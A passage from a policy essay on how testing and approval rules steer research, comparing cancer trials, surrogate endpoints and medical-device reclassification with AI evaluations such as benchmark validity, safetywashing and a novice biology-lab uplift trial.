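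A later registry has much better records of sponsors. Neel, Shulman and colleagues (2020), in *Sponsorship of oncology clinical trials in the United States according to age*, identified the sponsor for 99.8% of American cancer trials that started between 2007 and 2018. Among completed trials open only to adults, those with industry sponsors lasted 3.3 years on average, and the others lasted 4.0. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence. Firms ran proportionally more Phase 3 trials and fewer Phase 2 trials, and their trials enrolled a median of 100 patients, compared with 24 for other sponsors, so they may simply recruit faster. The sponsor also runs the trial but does not always pay for it. No completed trial in these data could have lasted much more than 11 years, so the very long trials that matter most to the argument are missing.

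### Patents or impatience

The cancer data cannot show whether firms avoid long trials because the trials use up patent time or because managers and investors are impatient. Both explanations raise the same worry for drug policy, but the difference matters for AI. An effect that came entirely from patents would be a poor guide to the AI industry, which depends on them less, whereas impatient investors can influence any firm.

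Long trials use up patent time. *Pharmaceutical “Nominal Patent Life” Versus “Effective Patent Life,” Revisited* (Morris and Kresh, 2024) examined more than a hundred of the best-selling drugs of 2012 and found an average effective patent life of 13.35 years, about two-thirds of the nominal 20. The sample includes only successful drugs, so the average leaves out any that firms never developed because too little of the patent would have remained.

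The claim that longer patents would lead firms to do more research is much harder to establish. Budish, Roin and Williams (2016) reviewed the evidence in *Patents and Research Investments* and found "essentially no credible empirical evidence" on how strongly research responds to patent length. Sakakibara and Branstetter had found no increase in research after Japan strengthened its patents in 1988. Qian found none after changes to drug patents in 26 countries, and Lerner found none after major reforms in 60 countries over 150 years. These results may understate the effect, because firms develop products for a world market and a change in one country's law affects only a small part of the reward. By contrast, Abrams's figures imply that an extra year of protection would raise patent filings by 66%, but firms may only have changed when they filed.

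The same review roughly estimates from the cancer data that each extra year of patent protection would raise research investment by 7–24%. The estimate holds only if shorter trials encourage research solely by leaving more time on the patent, which Budish and colleagues call a very strong assumption.

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offers a more direct test, because it reduced the profitable years of some drugs without changing their trials. It lets Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, negotiate the prices of selected drugs. Small-molecule drugs, which are mostly pills, become eligible for selection seven years after approval, and biologics, which are made from living cells, after eleven. *Do Early Signals Persist?* (2026), an analysis by the drug industry's National Pharmaceutical Council, reports that industry-funded trials of approved drugs fell from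 an average of 144 a month before the law to 92 after it, a drop of 36.6%. After allowing for earlier trends, it links the law to an immediate fall of about 12 trials a month and a continuing decline after that.

There are good reasons to doubt that the law caused most of this decline. Government-funded trials, which it should not have affected, also fell by 28.3% on the raw averages, although the council found no significant change in them once it allowed for earlier trends. The sample includes only drugs approved by March 2026, so it leaves out recent trials of drugs still in development but counts similar trials from earlier years whose drugs have since been approved. That would produce some decline even if nothing had changed. The council itself says its findings are not causal.

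NPC's comparison of the two kinds of cancer drug comes closer to isolating the effect of the shorter window. After the law, industry trials of small-molecule cancer drugs fell by 40.7% and trials of biologics by 36.3%. NPC reports the difference as an additional loss of 3.4 small-molecule trials a month. But judging by its totals, small-molecule trials were more common to begin with, at about 24 a month compared with 17, so an equal percentage fall in both groups would have produced a difference of about 2.4. The remaining loss of roughly one trial a month could reflect the four fewer years that small-molecule drugs have before eligibility.

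So-Yeon Kang of Georgetown University described a different result on the *Health Affairs* podcast *A Health Podyssey*. Kang and colleagues counted industry-sponsored trials from 2015 to 2024 and found that the total stayed roughly stable after the law. New trials fell only among companies whose drugs were in price negotiations, and other firms started enough trials to make up the difference. The council objects that counting every trial can hide an early effect on the drugs most exposed to the law. Both results are compatible with a modest response by some firms, but neither comes close to explaining the steep pattern in the cancer data.

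### A short lead in place of a patent

AI developers rely less on patents than drug firms do. The advantage they can protect is mostly a head start, the period when a new model does something that rivals' models cannot. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and computer chips, describes a repeating cycle in which a leading laboratory pulls ahead with an advance, then others identify what it did and reproduce it. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, speeds up the copying.

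How long such a lead lasts depends on who is following. The research group Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general capability index. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October. Leads over the nearest closed rival are now typically shorter. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch's index for about a year, but that the median stay since then has been about seven weeks.

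These figures measure the past. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Published gaps usually measure the first. A developer choosing a project needs an estimate of the second, which could be shorter if copying is getting easier or longer if the next advance is hard to reproduce.

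The sums in this example are invented, and the six-month lead is near the long end of those estimates. A developer could build a new capability for $400 million. It would bring in an extra $100 million a month in profit until a rival matched it, and nothing extra after that. A rule requires a test before release. The table shows the result if only the developer has to wait and if its rivals have to wait just as long.

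| Test before release | Only this developer waits | Rivals wait as long |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months of lead, $200m gain | 6 months of lead, $200m gain |
| 90 days | 3 months of lead, $100m loss | 6 months of lead, $200m gain, 3 months later |
| One year | No lead, $400m loss | 6 months of lead, $200m gain, a year later |

If the developer waits alone, a 90-day test uses up half of its lead and makes a profitable project not worth starting. The same test would use up all of a seven-week lead. A developer might wait alone if its rivals fell below the rule's computing or revenue thresholds, or if they sold in countries without such a rule.

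The last column differs from the drug case because a patent expires on a fixed date however long the trial takes, while a lead depends on when rivals can release. If every developer waits 90 days, each release moves back by 90 days and the gaps between them stay the same. In the Budish model, this is like a patent that starts at first sale. A patient firm loses no larger a share of its returns from the delay than society does, but impatient firms would still lose a larger share.

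Equal delays would do less to protect a developer working on a property that takes a long time to observe. Suppose a developer wants to sell a tutoring model that improves pupils' results over a school year, and a regulator will allow that claim only after a year-long trial. Rivals that make no such claim can release ordinary tutoring models in the meantime, and may replace them several times before the trial ends, when the tested model would already be old. Rivals could also copy the teaching method if the trial showed it worked, and they wouldn't have to pay for their own trial if the regulator accepted the first result. Most firms would do better to improve something they could demonstrate in a week, such as scores on mathematics questions.

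The same reasoning applies to harms that develop slowly, such as dependence on a companion chatbot. If nobody requires a year-long study, a developer that runs one before release gives up its lead for a result that may bring no sales. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that commercial incentives already leave AI companies doing too little research on the harms of products in use. Its examples include lawsuits alleging that Character.ai's chatbots encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic relationships with them. This fits the prediction that companies do little research on slow harms, but they may have reasons other than the time it takes, such as the risk that the findings will be used against them in court.

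### Where AI testing differs from a drug trial

Many AI tests are too short to have much of this effect. A developer can run an automated set of questions as fast as its computers can answer them, often within days, and can test early versions of a model while training continues. Five days of testing would use less than 3% of a six-month lead. Tests with human participants take longer, including the comparisons of people with and without a model that the FRONTIER Act's wording would call for. But even several weeks is short compared with the years cancer trials take. Few of the American rules would delay a release in any case.

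A developer can also use a model internally while waiting to sell it, perhaps to write software or help build the next model. A delay in sales therefore costs the developer less than it would cost a drug firm, which gets nothing from an unapproved pill. The wait that Amodei proposed in November would remove part of this advantage, because it would apply to using a much stronger model to build its successor.

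A developer's profits may also outlast its lead. In the illustration, profits vanish as soon as a rival catches up, much as a drug's do when cheap copies appear. But customers who have built their software around one AI model may not switch to a slightly better one, and Epoch's index does not measure market share. In the Budish model, a firm whose product nobody can profitably imitate has no reason to worry about its patent expiring, so long tests would distort its research choices only if it were impatient. AI developers probably lose some but not all of their profit when rivals catch up, but nobody has published a measurement of how much.

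The largest difference is that developers can change a model after releasing it. A drug firm that alters its molecule has a new drug and generally needs new trials. An AI developer can release a model after a short test, observe how people use it for a year and correct its faults. A rule that allowed this would let developers study properties that take a long time to measure without losing their lead over competitors, although users would face the risk in the meantime. But if a developer replaces its model every few months, nobody can observe a single version for a year, a problem that drug trials do not have, and the results will describe a product that is no longer on sale. Whether they apply to the replacement depends on how much the developer has changed.

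## Surrogate endpoints: what happens when a quicker measure is accepted

A regulator can shorten a long trial by accepting a surrogate endpoint, such as a change in blood cells, in place of survival. If long trials discourage some research, accepting a surrogate should bring some of it back. How much that research helps patients depends on how well the surrogate predicts survival.

### More trials for blood cancers

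Doctors can follow leukaemia by counting cells in the blood and bone marrow. Sidney Farber discovered chemotherapy in 1948 while working on leukaemia, partly because blood counts quickly showed whether a drug had put the disease into remission. The FDA has since accepted such measures as grounds for approving drugs against leukaemia and lymphoma. Budish and colleagues examined 39 cancer drug approvals from 1990 to 2002 and found that surrogate endpoints supported 92% of those for blood cancers and 53% of those for other cancers.

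A blood cancer had 112% more trials than a non-blood cancer with the same five-year survival rate. The difference falls to about 78% after adjusting for the number of patients and to about 59% after adjusting for years of life lost.

Blood cancers also don't get fewer trials when patients live longer. A survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with about 11% fewer trials among other cancers, but about 12% more among blood cancers. If surrogates only removed the extra waiting, the number of blood cancer trials should have stayed level as survival rose. The increase may be due to chance, or something besides trial length may attract research to the blood cancers that patients survive longest.

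Budish and colleagues tested whether blood cancers have more trials because they are easier to study. They looked at cancers that kill quickly, where survival trials are short anyway and a surrogate saves little time. Among these, blood cancers had about as many trials as other cancers. Blood cancers in general are therefore unlikely to be easier to study, though those with good survival might be.

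The 112% figure covers every trial, whoever paid for it, so some summaries are wrong to describe it as extra private investment. The comparison is therefore evidence that trial length affects research, but not that firms avoid long trials more than they should.

The effect is clearest in prevention drugs. The four approved ones that did not rely on publicly funded trials (diclofenac, celecoxib, Photofrin and the cervical cancer vaccines) used surrogate endpoints. The vaccine trials measured infection with human papillomavirus, which causes cervical cancer, so the firms did not have to wait for tumours to appear.

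Heart disease has a similar history. The Framingham Heart Study, which the US government funded for decades, found that high blood pressure and high LDL cholesterol raise the risk of heart disease. Later trials helped confirm that treating them was worthwhile, and the FDA accepted both as surrogates. Almost all the beta-blockers, ACE inhibitors and statins then reached the market on evidence that they lowered one or the other. Budish and colleagues point out that a single firm would have had little reason to pay for a study like Framingham, because its rivals could have used the surrogates too.

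### What a shorter wait might be worth

Budish and colleagues estimate from the blood-cancer comparison that cutting one year from the commercialization lag would raise the number of trials by 7–23%. For a surrogate that saves five years, compounding that estimate gives an increase of about 40% to 180%.

They also estimate what the longer wait for other cancers has cost patients. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved more for blood cancers than for other cancers, and the gap was widest where patients already lived longest. The calculation has four steps:

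1. Predict how much survival would have improved for each of the other cancers if it had followed the blood-cancer pattern. On average, five-year survival in 2003 fell 13.2 percentage points short of the prediction.
2. Convert the shortfall into years. In these data, going from no chance of surviving five years to certainty adds 8.1 years of life, so 13.2 points is worth about 1.07 years per patient.
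3. Multiply each cancer's own shortfall by the number of Americans diagnosed with it in 2003. The total is about 890,000 lost life-years.
4. Value each year at $100,000, which gives $89 billion for that one year's patients.

The 95% confidence interval runs from $7 billion to $172 billion, or very roughly from 70,000 to 1.7 million life-years. Even that range depends on the main assumption that other cancers would have made the same progress as blood cancers if their trials had been as short. This requires equally good surrogates for lung or breast cancer, and nobody knows whether they exist.

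Survival rates can also mislead, because screening finds cancers earlier and so makes patients appear to live longer after diagnosis, even if they die on the same day they would have without it. This bias probably weakened the result, since screening spread mainly for breast and prostate cancer and would have narrowed the gap. Much of the 890,000 figure is the ordinary benefit of having a drug sooner, which society would gain even if firms chose their projects perfectly, so the figure isn't an estimate of distortion.

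### Why a good predictor can be a bad surrogate

A surrogate can predict death accurately in every patient and still be misleading about whether a drug prevents deaths. Imagine 1,000 heart patients, half of whom have a high reading on a marker. Without treatment, 20% of those patients die within a year, compared with 8% of the others. A new drug lowers the reading in 300 of the 500 patients with high readings. The table shows how the drug affects deaths under three accounts of how the marker and the drug work.

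| Treatment | Deaths among patients with a high reading | Deaths among patients with a low reading | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 500 (8%) | 140 |
| Drug; the marker causes the extra deaths | 40 of 200 (20%) | 64 of 800 (8%) | 104 |
| Drug; the marker is only a sign of heart damage | 40 of 200 (20%) | 100 of 800 (12.5%) | 140 |
| Drug; the marker causes the extra deaths, but the drug adds 6 points of risk for everyone | 52 of 200 (26%) | 112 of 800 (14%) | 164 |

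Patients with a high marker reading die more often in every row, so the marker always looks like a good predictor. A trial that measured only the marker would find the same large improvement for all three drugs, even though one saves 36 lives, one saves nobody and one kills 24 people. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* calls the last case the "surrogate paradox", in which the treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment still makes the outcome worse.

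Data on individual patients are therefore not enough to validate a surrogate. Researchers also compare many randomized trials to check whether the drugs that improved the surrogate most also improved survival most. If the three drugs in the table came from three such trials, the marker would fail, because the drugs had identical effects on it but quite different effects on deaths. According to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, candidate surrogates usually pass the check on individual patients but pass the check across trials less often. One reason is side effects. Another is that doctors who see a surrogate improve or worsen may change a patient's treatment, which itself affects survival.

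Many surrogates in use have weak support of this kind. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* reports that most validation studies in cancer find low correlations between surrogates and survival or quality of life. Precision Medicine Online's *With New Authorities, FDA Continuing to Balance Access, Uncertainty* describes a study outside cancer by Joseph Ross of Yale and colleagues, which found that most of 37 markers the FDA accepts lacked strong evidence from published analyses of multiple trials. A marker with weak support may still predict patient outcomes, and in many cases researchers may not have enough trials to tell.

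Unreliable surrogates are a problem for the steering argument, because a firm choosing projects needs to know only whether the regulator will accept the surrogate. An accepted surrogate that doesn't predict the outcome it stands in for shortens trials as much as a good one, and should attract about as much research.

### The heart-rhythm trial

The best-known failure closely resembles the case in the last row of the table. After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those who have them are more likely to die suddenly. Regulators approved several drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) then tested whether the drugs also prevented deaths.

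In CAST, investigators first gave each patient a drug and monitored their heartbeat. Only patients whose extra beats the drug suppressed were then randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo, so the surrogate had already improved in everyone in the main comparison. According to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report of the CAST Study* (1991), 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were meant to control, accounted for two-thirds of all the deaths.

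The investigators stopped giving the two drugs in 1989, once the excess deaths became clear. Without a trial that counted deaths, firms would have had good reason to keep looking for drugs that suppressed abnormal heartbeats more completely.

A similar reversal happened with a drug for multiple myeloma, even though surrogates have a long record in blood cancers. The FDA approved melphalan flufenamide (Pepaxto) because the cancer responded to it in enough patients. A later trial found that the drug lengthened the time before the disease worsened, another common surrogate, but the trade publication GeneOnline reports that the same trial also found a harmful effect on survival.

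### What later trials found

Since 1992, the FDA's accelerated approval route has let firms sell a drug for a serious condition if a surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, provided they then run a trial to confirm it. The agency used the route 278 times between 1992 and 2021, according to ICER's *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026). Most of the recent approvals have been for cancer drugs.

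*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) followed 90 accelerated approvals from 2012 to 2020, counting each use of a drug separately. By November 2024, 27 had shown that patients lived longer and 30 had shown no survival benefit. The effect on survival was still unknown for the other 33, in some cases because the trials had no comparison group. Firms had withdrawn 16 of the 90. The FDA had converted 51 to regular approval, but only 25 of those had evidence of longer survival.

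A drug can help patients without extending their lives. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 confirmatory trials and found a significant effect on survival in 34. Of the 35 trials that reported quality of life, 14 found a significant effect on it. Of the 98 trials that could be graded on a European scale of clinical benefit, 46 scored high. Depending on the standard, between a third and a half of the trials assessed found a clear benefit.

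Naci and colleagues estimate that early access still gave older Americans in the Medicare programme 76,164 extra years of life between 2012 and 2022, at an additional cost of $20.1 billion. Three uses of drugs against melanoma and lung cancer produced 68% of the gain. For lymphoma, the estimates point to a small loss of life. This is surprising because lymphoma is a blood cancer, and Budish and colleagues describe the surrogates for blood cancers as valid and uncontroversial. But the lymphoma estimate is weak evidence, because it relies on survival differences that may be due to chance and assumes no gain from drugs that have no survival data.

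These figures compare getting a drug early with getting the same drug later, on the assumption that firms would have developed it either way. The blood-cancer comparison suggests that some drugs would never have existed without surrogates, so the study probably understates what surrogates contribute. It also leaves out the harm to patients if firms passed over better drugs because a weak surrogate made others look attractive. Neither study combines both effects, so the evidence doesn't show whether accepting surrogates more freely has been good for patients overall.

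In October 2025 George Tidmarsh, as director of the FDA's drug evaluation centre, said that the agency would compare the surrogates behind past accelerated approvals with what later happened to patients, in cancer and other diseases (BioCentury's *CDER Director George Tidmarsh's biomarker comments in his own words* (2025)). He also asked firms to avoid confirmatory trials in which patients in the comparison group later switch to the new drug. Switching can hide a survival benefit, which may partly explain why some drugs have not shown one.

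Two months earlier the agency had published draft guidance on measuring survival in cancer trials, in which it warned firms to watch for side effects that could shorten lives even when a treatment works against the tumour (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA proposes guidance on using overall survival endpoints in cancer drug trials*). The FDA is still open to surrogates, however. Its *Oncology Center of Excellence Guidance Documents* lists a January 2026 draft on using two more to support accelerated approval in multiple myeloma: complete response and minimal residual disease, the traces of cancer that remain after treatment.

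*Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a July 2026 study which found that most approvals of cancer drugs for adults over the past two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses based on surrogate endpoints. Unlike accelerated approvals, these do not automatically require a confirmatory trial.

### Test scores in place of harm

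AI developers already rely on quick measures, so a regulator that accepted them would not usually shorten testing, except for properties that take time to appear. If a two-week measure of a tutoring model had reliably predicted pupils' results a year later, a developer could use it on every new version, and the drug evidence suggests that more developers would then compete on how well their models teach. The same would apply to a short test that predicted whether people became dependent on a companion chatbot.

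Waiting longer would not let testers measure the catastrophic risks in most AI rules directly, because nobody can run a trial whose final outcome is an epidemic. Testers therefore measure something earlier in the chain of events. In biology, they often start with questions about laboratory methods or dangerous pathogens. A high score leads to harm only if the model can also pass its knowledge to someone who lacks it, and that person can do the practical work and obtains everything else a weapon requires. The score could be a poor guide to any of these steps, and a rule based on it would then steer developers wrongly.

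### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested a later step in the chain in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they brought 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into a Massachusetts laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

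The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, although they used a harmless virus. They received goals but no instructions. The main measure was how many of them completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks, as forecasters expected | 27% | 12% |
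| Completed all three central tasks, as observed | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Leading models had outscored human experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Forecasters, a mix of subject experts and people with a strong record of prediction, expected the models to more than double the success rate. But four people with AI and five without it completed the central tasks, which is no meaningful difference. The AI group did better at growing cells, but the difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. Including people who never succeeded, the AI group went an average of about six fewer days without success at that task.

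With only nine successes, the trial could not have reliably detected a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in an unplanned further analysis. It suggests that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three central tasks, the range is 0.69 to 2.35. This just includes the forecast 2.25-fold improvement, so the forecasters may have been right about how much AI would help, though they were plainly wrong about how hard the work was.

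The AI also seemed to help people make partial progress, as the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. A test that counted only finished work would not have shown this, and a person with more than eight weeks might turn such progress into success.

Hong and colleagues give two main explanations for the gap between benchmark and laboratory results. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In the DNA task, models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Participants may also not have made full use of the models, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But heavier users did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

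The trial is a closer measure of the final outcome than a set of questions, but it is still a surrogate. The organizers supplied the laboratory and materials, and the participants did not have to link the tasks into one project. Real attackers might have more training, more time or better tools. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

The result is also about old models. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial, and the AI group began using it partway through. The models on sale in December 2026 are far more capable than any the participants had, so the 2025 finding that AI helped little may not hold for them.

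### Safety scores that follow general ability

A surrogate can also fail by measuring something that developers were going to improve anyway. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether common safety benchmarks do this. "Safetywashing" is their term for presenting a gain in general ability as a gain in safety.

They scored 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to combine the 12 scores into the single weighted total that best separated the models. This total captured about 71% of the variation in the scores. They arranged every safety score so that higher meant safer, then ranked the models by general ability and by each safety benchmark and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means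 the rankings are in the same order, and −100% means they are in reverse order.

| Benchmark | What a high score should mean | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
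| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts meant to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the benchmarks of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so TruthfulQA was hardly distinguishable from an ability test. About half of the safety benchmarks tracked general ability closely, and Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which would. Even two scores for the same property could differ. For calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, the commonly used Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a score that isolates the error in the stated confidence had a correlation of only 20.1%.

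If a rule had required a good score on TruthfulQA, a developer could have met it by training a larger model, which it probably planned to do anyway. The rule would have changed the direction of research very little. The score would still have some meaning, because a more capable model may well repeat fewer falsehoods, which benefits its users. Ren and colleagues accept that greater ability can improve such properties, but they advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that it will not solve.

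The WMDP benchmark (short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) raises a different difficulty. It consists of questions about knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and a model scores well for safety by getting them wrong. Ren and colleagues consider it resistant to safetywashing, since a developer cannot improve the score by making its model more capable. But the strong negative correlation means that models ranked in nearly the reverse order of their general ability, so a regulator could have predicted most of the ranking from general ability alone. The correlation is not evidence that more capable models are more dangerous, though they may be. A regulator learns more from the score once a developer has deliberately removed dangerous knowledge from a model, because that knowledge can then fall behind the model's other abilities.

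These correlations describe models from 2024 and earlier, which ranged from very small to fairly large. Such a wide range would tend to produce strong correlations, and the leading models of any one year might show weaker ones. The correlations also change over time. ANLI, a set of language questions that researchers chose because earlier models got them wrong, may once have measured something separate from general ability, but by 2024 its correlation with general ability was 81.5%. A regulator would need up-to-date correlations before relying on any of these tests.

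### Which AI measures have been validated

By medicine's standard, an AI measure would be validated if changes in the score, across many models, had predicted changes in harm or at least in what people could do with the model. Neither of these studies meets that standard for any benchmark. Hong and colleagues compared AI with no AI, and participants could switch freely between models, so the trial can't show whether a model with a higher score gives more help. Testing that would take several similar trials, each with models at a different level. If models that scored 40%, 60% and 80% on a biology test gave novices steadily more help, the test would be a useful surrogate even if all three effects were smaller than forecasters expected.

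The present evidence differs from one measure to another:

- **Biology question sets** measure what a model knows. Their use as a measure of help to novices is unproven, and the 2025 trial gives some reason to think that they overstated it. They may be a better guide to how much a trained biologist could gain.
- **WMDP** can help to check whether a developer has removed dangerous knowledge. Its correlation with general ability does not establish that it predicts harm.
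- **TruthfulQA, ETHICS and MT-Bench** failed a simpler check in 2024, because they mostly ranked models by general ability.
- **Jailbreak tests** passed that check, so they measured something separate. They have not thereby shown that a model which resists known attacks will resist new ones.

Some tests need less validation because succeeding at them is already close to causing the harm, as when GPT-4 Turbo exploited software flaws. A model that fails the test is a harder case, because a regulator would be treating failure as a surrogate for safety.

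Paying for validation presents the same problem in AI as in heart disease, because every developer could use a validated test, whoever paid for it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several leading developers support, helped fund the novice trial, which is one way to share the cost. Validation would also need repeating, because a test that predicted outcomes for earlier AI models could fail to do so for a new one. Pepaxto similarly failed in a field where surrogates had a long record.

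## Approval costs and thresholds: which projects and firms are deterred

A test that costs too much can stop a project, even if the test is quick and accurate. Much of the cost of approval is the same whether a product sells a thousand units or a million, so it falls hardest on products with small markets.

Medical devices are one example of how much approval can cost. The FDA sorts types of medical device into three classes by risk. For Class I, firms generally only have to register their facilities. For Class II, they usually have to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and for Class III they generally need clinical evidence. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, cites a survey of 204 mostly early-stage firms in which the average cost of getting through the process was $24 million for Class II and $75 million for Class III.

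The table applies those averages to three imaginary devices and treats registration in Class I as free.

| Expected lifetime profit before approval costs | In Class III | In Class II | In Class I |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20m | $55m loss | $4m loss | $20m gain |
| $50m | $25m loss | $26m gain | $50m gain |
| $200m | $125m gain | $176m gain | $200m gain |

A firm would build the $200 million device under any of the three regimes. Whether it would build the other two devices depends on the class, although their engineering is the same in every column.

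Averages also hide differences between firms. The same rule costs a start-up more than a company that has taken ten devices through review. The established company knows what evidence the agency wants and can pay its staff from existing sales while it waits, whereas the start-up has to learn the process and raise money to survive the delay.

### What happened when the FDA eased its reviews

The FDA sometimes moves an established type of device into a lower regulatory class. Rogers, an economist at Indiana University, used the changes made between 1980 and 2015 to estimate what the stricter reviews had been preventing. On its own initiative, the agency moved 12 types, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, from Class III to Class II. It moved a larger number from Class II to Class I.

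The method compares how much an outcome changed for reclassified devices with how much it changed for comparable devices. If yearly patents rose from 8 to 22 for a reclassified device and from 8 to 10 for comparable devices, the estimated effect would be 12 extra patents a year. Rogers used three comparison groups: devices with a similar record before the change, devices that treat similar conditions, and devices that the FDA reclassified later. Reclassified and comparison devices had followed similar trends for a decade beforehand. Firms also had trouble predicting the FDA's timing (the contact lens decision took nearly ten years), so they are less likely to have planned around it.

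| Outcome | Strict to moderate review (Class III to II) | Moderate to minimal review (Class II to I) |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 140–315% more, with a similar rise in devices submitted to the FDA | 62% more, but not statistically significant against the preferred comparison group |
| Firms entering for the first time | 600% more | 72% more |
| Price of procedures that use the device | No clear change | 32% lower |
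| Serious harm to patients | No consistent change | Hospitalizations 61–71% lower |

The 600% figure starts from a very low base. Before the move from Class III to Class II, a typical device type attracted one new firm every ten years, and afterwards it attracted about seven in the same period. The 600% is also based on FDA submissions, while the 72% is based on patents. Measured by patents, new entry rose by 164–284% after the move. The 315% is the top of the range in the paper's introduction, but the detailed results go up to 337%.

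Submissions to the FDA jumped as soon as the rules changed, which suggests that firms already had products they had not thought worth taking through the strict review, or that they were selling only in Europe, where the rules were looser. Patents rose over several years, which suggests new research. This is about the most direct evidence available of projects that a rule had stopped.

Firms with the least experience of the FDA responded most to the move to Class II. The least experienced quarter submitted about 850% more new devices after the change, and the most experienced quarter about 50% more. The smallest firms also had the largest increases in patents. Strict review had therefore favoured established companies.

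The kind of research changed too. Rogers sorted the patents by topic and found that the move to Class II greatly increased work on catheter delivery systems and on coatings and polymers. The move to Class I increased work on connectors and other modular parts, which fits an effort to cut costs. Patents for similar devices did not fall, so the extra work does not seem to have come at their expense. Rogers suggests that many inventors are doctors who stay within one narrow specialty. On this evidence, easing the rules increased research on each device more than it moved research between devices. AI developers might behave differently, since the same staff and computers can work on many capabilities.

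The fall in prices is less certain than the other findings. The estimate covers 15 device types that a language model matched to outpatient procedures. When Rogers used human coders' matches, which covered 48 types, the estimated fall was only about 13%.

### Why some devices became safer

Surprisingly, patients came to less harm after the FDA stopped reviewing a device. Rogers attributes this to legal liability. In the 1990s, a firm sued over a Class II device could often defend itself by pointing to the FDA's clearance. A firm whose device moved to Class I did not have that defense, so it had more to lose from an injury and more reason to prevent one.

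Differences between firms fit this explanation. Large firms became more than 150% more likely to patent a safety improvement. Small firms, which can escape large damages by going bankrupt, responded less, and harm from their devices also fell less. In 2015 the FDA lifted review for another group of devices whose makers had already lost the legal defence, and safety did not improve. The move from Class III to Class II left the defence in place, and Rogers found no consistent change in safety after that move, although the preferred comparison suggests more hospitalizations.

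A similar trade-off could arise in AI if a law let developers cite a passed evaluation as a defence in court. Developers who are now cautious because they fear lawsuits might rely partly on the evaluation instead. Whether that made models safer would depend on how well the evaluation measured harm.

In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, apparently written about an earlier draft, Matthew Fiedler, a health economist at the Brookings Institution, notes that part of the apparent effect could come from a change in who was reporting injuries. The FDA's injury database began taking reports from hospitals in 1991, from distributors and volunteers in 1993, and from manufacturers in 1996, and many of the moves to Class I came at around that time. Rogers's current version includes a check that divides injuries by the number of procedures, using insurance data that begin in 1996, and finds similar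 results. This check should avoid most of the problem, but it covers only the 15 device types with matching procedures.

Fiedler also doubts that the Class III results would apply to other devices. The FDA chose types that it thought it could safely move to a lower class, and these differ greatly from the types that remained in Class III. Rogers accepts that the estimates describe lower-risk devices within each class, and improvements to existing technology rather than new inventions.

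The age of a technology also seems to matter. Rogers estimates that easing review stops making injuries more severe once a device type has been on the market for about 30 years (for a move from Class III to II) or 63 years (from Class II to I). These ages are rough because they are where a fitted straight line crosses zero. Doctors and manufacturers had decades to learn how these devices fail, whereas ChatGPT has been public for four years and the models behind it have changed many times.

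### The extra cost of being first

Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* describes a study of 30 years of FDA records by Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School. Stern found that pioneers, the firms with the first device of its kind, spent about 34% longer in the approval process than the first firm to follow them, a difference of a little over seven months. Stern put the cost of that delay at 7% or more of the device's expected lifetime revenue. The share of firms short of money was 25–52% lower among pioneers than among followers, which is consistent with small firms waiting for someone else to go first.

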